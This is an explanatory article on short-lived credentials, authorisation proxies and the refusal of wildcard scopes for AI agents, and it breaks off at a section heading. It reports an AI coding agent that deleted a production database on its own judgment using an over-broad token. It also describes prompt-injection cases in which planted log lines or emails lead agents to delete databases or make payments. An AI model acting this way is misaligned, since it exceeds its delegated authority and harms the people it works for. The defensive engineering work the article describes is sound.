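# Short-lived credentials and the refusal of wildcard scopes for AI agents

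## Credentials, scopes and wildcards

Short-lived credentials limit how long an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to act on other systems) has access, and refusing wildcard scopes limits what it can reach. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. It used a token that the company had made for adding and removing web domains, according to the founder's account in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*.

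The first control is an authorisation proxy, a trusted service between the agent and the system it works on. It issues credentials that each cover a single task and last a short time. The second is a policy engine, software that checks a request against a set of written rules and returns allow or deny. Here it rejects any credential that would permit everything. Both controls are described using a few terms from web security, most of which predate AI agents.

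The example used throughout is a company with four databases: development, staging, production and billing. Five actions are possible on each: read, write, restart, snapshot (save a copy of its current state) and delete. That makes 20 pairs of action and resource. An agent must restart the staging database, so it needs only one of these pairs.

### What an agent does with a credential

A language model only produces text, so to act it writes a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program that runs the model carries out the call and returns the result, which the model may use to choose its next step. When the tool reaches a protected service, the request has to carry a credential, which is data that the service accepts as proof that it may carry out the request.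 The service receives the credential and the request but not the reasoning behind them. Railway, the company that hosted the PocketOS database and has since recovered the data, treated the agent's deletion request exactly as it would have treated one from a deployment script, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service gives to a customer and that commonly works until somebody revokes it. An access token is more specific, because its issuer states which service it is for, what it permits and when it expires. Many web services issue access tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0. Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that an application that needed a user's data previously took the user's password, which gave it access to everything until the password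 changed. Changing the password was the only way to cut off one application, and it cut off all the others too. Under OAuth, someone who wants a printing service to fetch her photos logs in at an authorisation server, which issues the printing service a token for that purpose. The printing service presents the token to the resource server, which stores the photos, and never sees the password.

Because access tokens expire, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token. The application sends this only to the authorisation server, to obtain a new access token of the same or narrower scope. Anyone who protects an agent with short-lived tokens has to consider where the refresh token is stored, because a thief who takes it along with a five-minute access token can keep obtaining new access tokens, unless the authorisation server also requires proof of who is asking.

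Most of these tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in the same way, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The client, OAuth's word for the application making the request, only has to put the string in a header of its web request after the word "Bearer". The agent at PocketOS, for example, needed only a string it had found in a file. Jones and Hardt recommend a lifetime of an hour or less, so that a leaked token does less damage.

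Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and outside tools and data. Its authorisation rules build on *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2025), a draft replacement for the two documents of 2012. The rules require a tool server to reject any token that was not issued for it, and they recommend short token lifetimes. But authorisation is optional. Where agent and tool communicate through a program's standard input and output, as they usually do on a developer's own machine, the rules direct the tool to take its credentials from the environment instead, which can mean using whatever keys the developer has left there.

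### Inside a token

An access token for the running example could look like this once decoded:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://auth.example.com/",
  "sub":   "agent-17",
  "aud":   "https://databases.example.com/",
  "iat":   1791374400,
  "exp":   1791374700,
  "scope": "db:staging:restart"
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token, here the one that manages the company's databases. The token was issued (`iat`) at noon UTC on 7 October 2026 and expires (`exp`) five minutes later, with both times given in seconds since the start of 1970. The scope defines which actions the token permits on which resources.

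The format is a JSON Web Token, and the rules for using it as an access token come from Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, who also requires an identifier for the client and one for the token itself. The issuer signs the token, so a holder who changes the expiry or the scope breaks the signature. (Other services issue an opaque string and look up the same information on their side.)

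Bertocci's standard sets stricter rules for two of the three protective fields, audience and expiry, than for the third, scope. A resource server must reject a token whose audience does not include that server. It must also reject an expired token, with a leeway of usually no more than a few minutes for clocks that disagree. The token "should" contain a scope field if the client asked for a scope, and the resource server "should" take it into account, but the standard does not specify how. Each service uses its own code to compare a scope with a request, so two services can both follow the standard and protect their customers very differently.

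### Authentication is not authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may carry it out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, describes authentication as supplying the "who" that an authorisation decision needs. When an agent makes the request, the service must identify both the agent software and the person it acts for, and must also capture that person's intention to delegate.

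The difference shows in the errors that a service returns. If the agent in the example presents its token ten minutes after issue, the service follows Jones and Hardt's rules and returns status 401 with the code `invalid_token`, and the client may fetch a new token and try again. If the token is fresh but the request is to delete the production database, the service should return status 403 with the code `insufficient_scope`, because the token is genuine but does not permit the deletion.

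In the PocketOS case, the token on disk had access to the whole account, so once Railway's interface had authenticated it, an authorisation check had no grounds to refuse its requests within that account. Abdelwahab summarises how the interface has always worked as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a request that changes something.

### Three ways to permit everything

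Hardt defines the OAuth scope field as a list of case-sensitive strings separated by spaces, and leaves the authorisation server to decide which strings exist and what they mean. Jones and Hardt point out that there is no central registry of these strings. Each string can contain any printable ASCII character except the space, the double quotation mark and the backslash, so an asterisk is allowed but has no special meaning in the grammar. The scope `db:*` may stand for every action on every database on one service, but be a misspelt name that matches nothing on another.

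A wildcard scope permits everything in a class, and it takes three forms. The most obvious is an asterisk. The second is a name that means the same thing less obviously, such as `admin` or `full-access`. The third is a missing scope. If a client requests a token without stating a scope, Hardt requires the authorisation server either to apply its own default scope or to reject the request. Bertocci's rules allow a valid token with no scope field. What such a token permits depends on the resource server. If the server treats a missing scope as no restriction, the token permits everything.

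The following counts are for the 20 pairs in the running example. They assume a service that gives the asterisk its usual meaning and treats both `admin` and a missing scope as unlimited.

| Scope in the token | Pairs permitted | Deletions among them |
|---|---|---|
| `db:staging:restart` | 1 | 0 |
| `db:*:restart` | 4 | 0 |
| `db:staging:*` | 5 | 1 |
| `db:*` | 20 | 4 |
| `admin` | 20 | 4 |
| no scope field | 20 | 4 |

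A search for asterisks would find three of the six rows but miss two of the three that permit everything. Each string in a list of scopes can only add access, so a token with the scope `db:staging:restart admin` permits as much as one with `admin` alone.

People often grant broad scopes without meaning to. Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The Model Context Protocol has a milder version of this problem. Under its rules, a client should request only the scopes it needs, and the server can list them. If the server doesn't, the client should request every scope the server advertises, or omit the scope if none are advertised. The protocol's justification is that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes matter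 on an unfamiliar service, and that the authorisation server and the user can still narrow the request. The advertised list is also meant to be minimal, with more scopes requested on demand, but these safeguards depend on a carefully configured server and an attentive user.

An OAuth authorisation server may ignore all or part of the scope a client requests, provided it tells the client what scope it granted. Defenders can use this rule to limit access, because a client that requests `db:*` is not entitled to receive it.

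### Why agents make this harder

A wildcard scope breaks the rule of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. Following it for an ordinary restart script is mostly a matter of diligence. Somebody can read the script, see that it makes the same single call to one database every time it runs, and write a scope to match.

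An agent has no such list of calls to read, because it gets a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes. Surapani and colleagues observe that planning steps, retrieved documents, earlier tool outputs and arguments written by the model may all come between the original request and the action. The instruction can also be loose. South contrasts a button click, which is a clear and recordable grant of intent, with a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice that the agent has to interpret. An agent told to restart the staging database may hit an error, read the logs, conclude that the storage is corrupt and decide to delete and recreate it. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS deletion similarly, saying that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it settled on deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway has an interest in that account, though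 the founder's version of how the agent came to act is similar. South concludes that granting permissions in advance to such a flexible program conflicts with least privilege. The difficulty is real, since a scope limited to the expected steps will sometimes block a legitimate one.

Other people can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow their instructions. For instance, someone could plant a line in a database log stating that the approved repair is to delete the production copy. Surapani and colleagues class this as a way of bypassing authorisation, because the agent uses the user's authority to follow text that has none. Their example is an email inbox, which an agent needs permission to read but anyone can send messages to.

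The program in this pattern is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates source code for a machine to run, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The University of Texas lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, because it recorded usage there, but ordinary users did not. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write to the file.

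An agent with `db:*` is a deputy of this kind, and any document it reads could confuse it. Training a model to ignore planted instructions may make the confusion rarer, while a narrow scope limits the damage, whether the cause is an attacker or the agent's own bad guess. With `db:staging:restart`, the worst a planted log line can make the agent do with the token is restart staging at a bad moment. That limit holds only if the agent can't reach a stronger credential, as the agent at PocketOS could.

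### The request from end to end

In the running example, the agent asks the proxy to restart the staging database. The proxy identifies the agent and passes the proposed scope, `db:staging:restart`, to the policy engine, which compares it with the company's rules for the task and returns allow. If the proposed scope had been `db:*`, the engine would have returned deny, and there would be no token to misuse. The proxy obtains a token for that approved scope alone, with a lifetime of five minutes, and either gives it to the agent or attaches it to the agent's request. The database service checks the token's signature, audience and expiry, compares the scope with the requested action, and restarts the staging database. If the agent then tries to delete the production database with the same token, the service returns a 403 error.

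## How the proxy issues a credential for one task

An authorisation proxy follows a fixed order when it issues a credential. The agent proves which program it is, then asks for one action on one resource for a stated time. If the policy engine allows the request, a separate component mints the token by using a stronger credential to create a narrower, shorter-lived one. The token later expires, and the proxy logs every step.

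*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes this sequence in enough detail to apply to the running example. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Hartman submitted it as an individual and it belongs to no IETF publication stream, so it has no standing as a standard. The first version was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and no later one had appeared by August. The draft contains a design and a threat model but no test results, so it can show how someone might build such a proxy but not how well one performs.

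### The agent's first credential

The proxy should issue credentials only to agents it can identify, but an agent normally needs a credential to identify itself. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. Storing an API key next to the agent doesn't solve it, because anyone who steals the key can ask the proxy for anything the agent could.

The design separates the agent's identity from its authority to act. The bootstrap identity only establishes which program is running. The system grants authority for an action after it evaluates the user, the policy and the requested call. Someone who steals only the bootstrap identity can't use it to open a database, but can still send requests to the policy engine in the agent's name.

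The bootstrap identity is a workload identity, which the platform gives to a running program and which can be verified cryptographically. Hartman uses SPIFFE, an open standard for these identities, and SPIRE, software that issues them. A small SPIRE service runs on the same machine as the AI agent. In Protocol Explorer's *CB4A*, a walk-through of the draft, the agent calls this service over a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The agent needs no password because SPIRE checks the machine's platform and the process making the call, which the operating system can identify. The agent then receives a certificate or signed token containing a name such as `spiffe://example.com/agent/priya/agent-17`, where Priya is the engineer whose session it is. By default, this identity lasts an hour. The agent can't renew it and must pass the checks again to get a new one.

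These checks establish which process is running, but they can't detect what has influenced it. An agent that has read a planted instruction is still the same process on the same machine, so it passes. The checks also depend on a platform that can confirm the identity of its programs. Hartman expects the design to work on a single workstation as well as in a data centre, but Surapani and colleagues list attestation outside controlled infrastructure as an open problem. This matters for coding agents, which often run on a developer's laptop.

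### The request and the decision

With its identity established, the agent fills in a structured request, which Hartman calls a task request envelope. For the running example it could look like this, with the random identifiers and the signature shortened:

```
{
  "envelope_version": "1.0",
  "agent_svid": "spiffe://example.com/agent/priya/agent-17",
  "request_id": "7c1e...",
  "timestamp":  "2026-10-07T12:00:00Z",
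  "target": {
    "service":  "databases",
    "action":   "restart",
    "resource": "staging",
    "scope":    ["db:staging:restart"]
  },
  "justification": {
    "task_id":     "ticket-481",
    "description": "Staging database has stopped responding"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 300,
  "signature": "MEUC..."
}
```

The agent signs the envelope with its workload identity's key and sends it to the policy engine. The signature prevents anyone from altering the request on the way. But an agent under someone else's influence can still produce a valid signature for `db:production:delete`, so a valid signature doesn't mean the request is sensible.

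Hartman bases the decision on the agent's identity, whether the service, action and scope match the written policy, and how the request compares with the agent's past behaviour. The engine also assigns the request to an approval tier. It could approve a staging database restart immediately. A moderate-risk request goes to a person, and a destructive one goes to a person who must confirm it with a multi-factor login. The engine may also grant a narrower scope than the agent requested, so a request for `db:staging:*` could come back as `db:staging:restart`.

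The policy engine must not use the written description in the justification when it decides on a request. A language model writes that description, and an attacker who plants a log line to make an agent delete the production database can include a convincing reason for the deletion. If the engine, or a second language model advising it, considered the reason, the attacker could keep rewording it until the request was approved. Hartman therefore keeps the justification only as evidence of what the agent claimed to be doing, for investigators to read later.

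The person who approves a moderate-risk request sees the justification next to the agent's identity and the requested scope, so a persuasive falsehood can influence that person even though it can't influence the software. Hartman's conclusion that no risk remains from manipulated justifications if implementers follow the specification is therefore too strong.

Because the engine ignores the justification, it can establish that this agent may restart staging, but it can't distinguish a restart that Priya requested from one that the agent decided on by itself. The `task_id` field is supposed to refer to her original instruction, but the agent fills it in. To enforce a limit for each task, a proxy has to get the task from another source, such as a ticket that a person opened, before it can work out which permissions the task needs.

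### Keeping the decision apart from the credentials

Hartman's other main design choice is to split the proxy in two. The policy engine, which he calls the policy decision point, must make every policy decision without ever handling a credential. The component that mints tokens, the credential delivery point, accepts only decisions that the policy engine has signed, each of which specifies the exact scope and lifetime to issue.

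The policy engine is the more exposed of the two because it processes text written by agents. A crafted value in the `resource` field might exploit a flaw in how the engine evaluates its rules. Hartman tries to prevent this by requiring the engine to convert every field to a fixed data type before evaluation and forbidding it to build rules from strings. The engine also holds no credentials for an attacker to steal if these measures fail.

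The minting component has access to a vault, a protected store for the company's long-lived credentials. For the restart it takes out the credential that administers the databases, uses it to obtain a token for `db:staging:restart`, and immediately wipes the original from memory. The agent receives the new token and calls the database service directly. (The draft also describes a proxy that keeps the credential and attaches it to each request, and it can tie a token to a key held by the agent.)

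An attacker who controls the policy engine can sign an approval for any scope, and the minting component will honour it. If he also controls an agent that can receive the tokens, he can access the databases for as long as he controls both. He still can't get the long-lived credential, so he can't copy it and use it elsewhere after the company has shut him out. Hartman's claim that compromise of one component "does not yield the other" is true of the policy engine only in this limited sense. An attacker inside the minting component is a worse problem because he can read each credential as it leaves the vault. Hartman rates this threat as critical and accepts that minting unavoidably exposes the credential for a short time.

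The token expires at a fixed time, and the agent gets no refresh token. If the agent has to restart staging again ten minutes later, it proves its identity again and submits a new request.

The proxy records requests, decisions, issued tokens and expiries in a log that can only grow. Each entry contains the agent's identity, a hash of the envelope, the decision and who approved it, the scope, the lifetime and the target. A hash is a short fingerprint, so anyone can later check that a stored envelope is the one the agent submitted. The entries are also chained by their hashes, so a deletion can be detected. Neither half of the proxy can edit the log. If the log is unavailable, the proxy issues no credentials.

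Use of the token is harder to record because the agent sends it directly to the database service, so the restart request doesn't pass through the proxy. Hartman recommends monitoring the service's logs for calls that don't match any token the proxy issued.

### A token exchange

For services that use OAuth, the minting step can be a token exchange, which the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, defines. The proxy sends the authorisation server a token it already holds and asks for a different one. In the running example the proxy holds a standing token for agent-17 that covers all four databases, which the agent itself never sees. The proxy sends this request, shown here on several lines and without the usual web encoding:

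```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

audience=https://databases.example.com/
&scope=db:staging:restart
&subject_token=eyJhbGciOi...
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
```

The `grant_type` identifies the request as a token exchange. The `subject_token` is the standing token, and the field after it gives its format. The audience and scope describe the token that the proxy wants. The server replies:

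```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
Cache-Control: no-store

{
  "access_token":      "eyJhbGciOi...",
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token",
  "token_type":        "Bearer",
  "expires_in":        300,
  "scope":             "db:staging:restart"
}
```

Decoded, the new access token is the one from the start of the running example.

The standard leaves much of the protection to the authorisation server. *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a guide by the OAuth software company Authlete, lists scope and audience as optional parameters and has no field for a lifetime, so the five-minute lifetime has to be set in the server's own configuration. Whether the caller must authenticate also depends on the deployment, according to *RFC 8693* by the blogger martinuke0 (2026). A server that doesn't require authentication will accept a stolen standing token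 from anybody. The message format also doesn't make the new token narrower than the old one. Curity's *OAuth Token Exchange Flow* explains that the server issues the token according to its own policies, so somebody has to write a policy that compares the two scopes.

When the agent works for Priya, the exchange can carry both identities. Her token becomes the `subject_token`, and the agent's own token goes into an optional field, `actor_token`. The new token then contains these two claims:

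```
"sub": "priya",
"act": { "sub": "agent-17" }
```

The token now shows the database service that agent-17 is acting on Priya's authority. The IETF calls this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the token would contain only Priya's name. South argues that agents should stop impersonating users, because nobody is clearly accountable when an agent can't be distinguished from its user. With the `act` claim, an investigator can tell whether Priya or her agent restarted the database.

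### Minting on AWS and GitHub

Cloud services have their own minting interfaces. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), permissions belong to roles, which a program can take on for a limited time. Each role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume it, and a permissions policy, which lists what it can do. The proxy calls an operation named AssumeRole and may pass a session policy that restricts this one session. If the four databases were on AWS, the proxy could send these parameters:

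```
RoleArn:          arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/db-operator
RoleSessionName:  agent-17-ticket-481
SourceIdentity:   priya
DurationSeconds:  900
Policy:
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect":   "Allow",
    "Action":   "rds:RebootDBInstance",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:eu-west-1:111122223333:db:staging"
  }]
}
```

AWS returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, which the agent uses together. The session name and source identity appear in the AWS logs, so the company can trace the restart to the ticket and to Priya.

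The proxy requests a credential lasting 900 seconds (15 minutes) because that is the minimum, according to AWS's *AssumeRole* reference page. The default is an hour and the maximum is 12 hours. Hartman describes minted tokens as lasting "seconds to minutes" and lists AssumeRole among the ways to obtain them, but a proxy can't use this operation to get the five-minute credential in the running example.

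The length of the session policy is limited too. The policies in a request may total no more than 2,048 characters, and their compressed form has a separate limit. A policy that names every resource in a large task can be too long, and a developer under time pressure may well replace the list with an asterisk because that is the quickest way to shorten it.

GitHub, which hosts source code, has a similar mechanism for GitHub Apps, programs that an organisation installs with access to some of its repositories. Suppose the agent has to read the restart instructions in a repository called `db-runbook` before it acts. The proxy first creates a signed token that identifies the app. It then sends a POST request to `/app/installations/INSTALLATION_ID/access_tokens`, with the installation's number filled in and this body:

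```
{
  "repositories": ["db-runbook"],
  "permissions":  { "contents": "read" }
}
```

GitHub returns an installation access token with its expiry time, its permissions and, where applicable, the repositories it covers. The token lasts an hour. A request can name up to 500 repositories, but the token can't include a repository or permission that the app lacks.

On both services, a missing restriction again works as a wildcard. Without a `permissions` field, a GitHub token has every permission the organisation granted to the app, and without a list of repositories it reaches all of the app's repositories. An AWS session without a session policy has everything its role permits. The minting component can guard against this by refusing to send a GitHub request that lacks either the permissions or the repositories, or an AWS request that lacks a session policy.

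### Role and session policy

On AWS, an agent can do only what the role and the session policy both permit. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* states the rule as an intersection:

*effective permissions = role ∩ session policy*

A session policy can remove permissions from a role but never add any. AWS gives the example of a role that can list, read, write and delete the files in a storage area. If the session policy names only listing, reading and writing, the session can't delete files.

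In the running example of 20 pairs, the agent's access depends heavily on the role. Suppose the role `db-operator` permits restart and snapshot on all four databases, for a total of eight pairs, and the role `db-admin` permits all 20. The last two columns count the pairs the agent ends up with.

| Session policy | Pairs it names | With `db-operator` | With `db-admin` |
|---|---|---|---|
| restart on staging | 1 | 1 | 1 |
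| every action on staging | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| every action on every database | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| delete on production | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no session policy | none | 8 | 20 |

When the session policy is exact, both roles produce the same single pair. They differ when the proxy makes a mistake, such as putting a wildcard for staging in the session policy. Under `db-operator`, the agent can then restart and snapshot the staging database, but under `db-admin` it can also delete it. No session policy can permit deletion under `db-operator`, because the role itself doesn't. A company that relies on session policies alone therefore needs the proxy to get every one right.

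Other AWS policies can change the result. A permissions boundary, which sets the maximum for a role, joins the intersection as another set. An explicit deny in any applicable policy overrides an allow. But AWS also lets a company attach a policy directly to a resource, such as a storage area for database snapshots. If that policy names the individual session, AWS adds its permissions after creating the session, and the session policy doesn't limit them:

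*effective permissions = (role ∩ session policy) ∪ permissions granted to the session by name*

A proxy that calculates only the intersection would underestimate what such an agent can do. The session's full name includes the `RoleSessionName` that the proxy chose, so if the proxy chooses a new one for each task, an old resource policy is unlikely to match.

### When the agent acts for a person

So far the calculation ignores Priya's own permissions. AWS doesn't evaluate the policies of whoever calls AssumeRole, because the caller temporarily gives up its original permissions in exchange for the role's. If the role can restart the production database and Priya can't, she could ask her agent to do it. The agent would be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

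The remedy is to add the user's permissions as a third set:

*effective permissions = role ∩ session policy ∩ user*

Suppose Priya may read, write, restart and snapshot the development and staging databases, which makes eight pairs. The role `db-operator` also has eight, but the two sets share only four, which are restart and snapshot on development and staging. If the session policy allows only a restart of staging, the result is one pair and the task can proceed. If a planted log line leads the agent to request a restart of production, and the policy engine wrongly approves it, the result is empty because Priya has no access to that database. An analyst who can only read the four databases shares no pairs with `db-operator`, so the agent can't restart anything for him.

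AssumeRole doesn't implement the third set, so either the proxy has to look up Priya's permissions and leave anything she lacks out of the session policy, or the target service has to check her permissions when the request arrives. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, its guidance for AI agents, favours the check at the service. It puts broad limits on the role and limits for a single operation in the session policy, and has the resource evaluate the user's permissions from a token sent with the call. This keeps the user's permissions current, but it works only for services that can read such a token. For other services, the proxy can do the calculation itself, though its copy of Priya's permissions may be out of date.

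The third set is only as narrow as the user's permissions. If Priya is an administrator with all 20 pairs, her permissions exclude nothing, and the role and session policy have to provide all of the restriction. This is likely in a small company, where the person running the agent may well administer everything.

### Handing work to a sub-agent

An agent often gives part of its task to a second agent, which then needs a credential too. Each handover may narrow the permissions but should never widen them. If the first agent holds permissions *P* and the second requests *Q*, the second receives *P* ∩ *Q*. The second agent's token should also expire no later than the first agent's.

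Suppose Priya's agent has to take a snapshot of the staging database and then restart it. The agent has a permission for each action, and it passes the snapshot task to a sub-agent with a token for `db:staging:snapshot`. If the sub-agent brings in a third agent, it can pass on only the snapshot permission, even though Priya's agent still has permission to restart the database.

Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen without this rule. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the sub-agent makes the payment with its own valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the sub-agent, but it can't detect that the user never delegated a payment. If the sub-agent had received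 a token derived from the agent's read-only token, the service would have refused the payment.

Existing systems don't reliably enforce the rule. On AWS, a session that assumes another role gets that role's permissions, including any the session didn't have before. If the agent's one-pair session could also assume `db-admin`, it could go from one pair to 20. AWS limits such a chained session to an hour and keeps the source identity, so Priya's name stays in the log, but neither measure restricts what the session can do. So the proxy has to leave the permission to assume other roles out of the session policy, and the trust policy of a powerful role shouldn't name agent sessions.

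Some token formats are built so that permissions can only be narrowed. Surapani and colleagues give the example of macaroons, which let a holder add restrictions such as a time limit, a single endpoint or a maximum number of uses. Each addition changes the signature in a way that later holders can't undo, so an agent can derive a weaker token for its sub-agent without contacting the issuer. The service that receives the token must still be able to interpret every restriction. A limit to "ticket 481" achieves little if the database service can't determine which operations belong to that ticket.

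One of the critical problems South lists is the lack of clear ways to narrow permissions along a chain of agents. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, proposes one protocol that combines token exchange, tokens tied to a key and structured descriptions of permissions, because no current specification defines how they fit together for agents. Like Hartman's design, the proposal is an individual Internet-Draft.

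## Who holds the credential, and how a proxy can fail

In the sequence described so far, the agent receives a minted token and calls the database service itself, so it can both use the token and reveal it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, see this combination as the main weakness of current deployments, because a planted instruction that makes an agent send a request can also make it send the credential to a stranger. Many agents instead hold API keys, which are riskier than minted tokens. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks still guide developers to keep these keys in unencrypted environment variables.

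Hartman describes three ways for a proxy to give an agent access. The proxy can attach the real credential to the agent's requests, issue the agent a short-lived token, or hand over a long-lived key and revoke it afterwards.

### Attach, mint or revoke

The agent can send its restart request to the proxy, which adds the database credential, forwards the request and returns the response. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for AI agents in healthcare, with a small proxy running beside each agent's container. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the key. The arrangement works with any service, including one that accepts only a permanent API key. However, every call takes two network hops, and the agent loses access if the proxy fails.

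With minting, a thief gets a real credential. He can restart the staging database from his own computer until the token expires, but he can't do anything outside its scope. The agent contacts the proxy once per token and then calls the service directly, so the proxy adds little delay. The service has to support short-lived tokens, and a token's scope can only be as narrow as the service's permissions allow.

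Hartman says in his comparison that minting has no single point of failure, but this is true only of tokens the proxy has already issued. Under his rules, the proxy issues no tokens if the policy engine, the minting component, the vault or the log is unavailable. An agent with five-minute tokens could therefore work for at most five minutes after the proxy failed.

The weakest arrangement gives the agent the long-lived key itself. If that key administers the databases, a thief can use all 20 pairs of action and resource until the proxy revokes it. If the revocation fails, the key stays live indefinitely. Revoking a key that other programs share would also cut them off, so the company needs a separate key for each task. Hartman reserves this arrangement for older services with no alternative. But the proxy can attach a credential to requests for those same services, so it's hard to see a use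 for giving the agent the key and revoking it later, except where the proxy can't handle the traffic.

| Arrangement | What a thief finds in the agent's memory | Delay | If the proxy fails | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy attaches the credential | At most a pass to the proxy | An extra hop on every call | Access stops at once | Any |
| Agent receives a minted token | A narrow credential that soon expires | One request per token | Access stops when the token expires | Those that issue short-lived tokens |
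| Agent receives a long-lived key | The full key | None after delivery | Access continues, and so may the key | Those where the proxy can revoke keys |

Hartman recommends minting wherever possible and attaching only as a fallback. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, prefers to combine the two. In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, he says that in the strongest setups the proxy obtains a short-lived credential for each call and attaches it. Thakker's version seems better for most agents. The proxy adds a network hop, but a language model usually takes much longer than that to choose its next call, so the delay matters mainly for large transfers.

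The evidence that attaching a credential to an agent's requests keeps it hidden from the agent comes from a small vendor test. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested the product of their own company, Corvic AI. They ran code in the agent's sandbox, the closed environment where it works, and looked for the credential in 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. The credential did not appear in any of the variables, files or responses, and a request to GitHub succeeded even though the code supplied no credential. All 16 checks had the expected result.

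A call to another service failed because the proxy put the key in a header and the service needed it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately, as a configuration fault that exposed nothing. They didn't test redirects, which might lead a proxy to send a credential to the wrong site. Their results show that the mechanism works under ordinary conditions, but give little evidence of how well it resists a determined attacker.

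### Tying a token to a key

If the agent does hold a token, the issuer can make a copy useless elsewhere by making the token sender-constrained, so that it works only for a party that can prove it holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023; RFC 9449) defines a way to do this for OAuth.

The agent begins by generating a key pair. It keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and shares the public key, which anyone can use to check them. The token request carries the public key and a proof signed with the private key. The authorisation server checks the proof and puts a hash of the public key into the new token:

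```
"cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }
```

In Hartman's design, the agent gives its public key to the minting component, which binds the token to that key. With a standard OAuth server, the agent would also have to sign a proof for the token request, and the proxy would have to forward the proof.

The agent then signs a new proof for every request it makes with the token. For the restart, the decoded proof could look like this, without its signature:

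```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "l8tF...", "y": "9VE4..." }
}
.
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bK...",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://databases.example.com/staging/restart",
  "iat": 1791374460,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2..."
}
```

The `jwk` field contains the public key. The lower part contains a unique identifier, the request's method and address, the time, and a hash of the access token. The agent sends the proof in one header and the token in another, with "DPoP" instead of "Bearer" before the token.

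The database service checks the signature with the public key in the proof. It confirms that the method and address match the request, that the proof is recent, and that the `ath` value matches the token. It also hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash in the token. If any check fails, it must refuse the request.

Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it, because he can't sign a proof. If he has also captured a proof, he can only repeat a request with the same method and address while the proof is recent. Fett and colleagues prefer a limit of seconds or minutes, and the service can block even these repeats by rejecting any proof whose identifier it has already received.

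The protection ends if the attacker controls the agent. An agent that follows a planted instruction signs the resulting request with its own key, and the signature is valid. An attacker who can read the agent's memory may find the private key next to the token and copy both. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, which would stop attackers from copying them. But as Fett and colleagues point out, someone who can run code on the client can still use a protected key to sign new proofs while the client is online.

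That attacker can also sign proofs with future dates and take them away to use later. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the service. Even without it, each proof is tied to one existing token, so proofs stored for a five-minute token are useless after five minutes.

The proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body. If the database service received every command at one address and read the action from the body, the same proof would be valid for both a restart and a deletion. The encrypted connection normally prevents outsiders from changing the body, and the token's scope still applies.

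The service also has to support DPoP. An older service will probably ignore the `cnf` field and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, which removes the protection without raising an error. For such services, Hartman has the proxy check the proof and then attach the real credential.

### A coding sandbox and a vault

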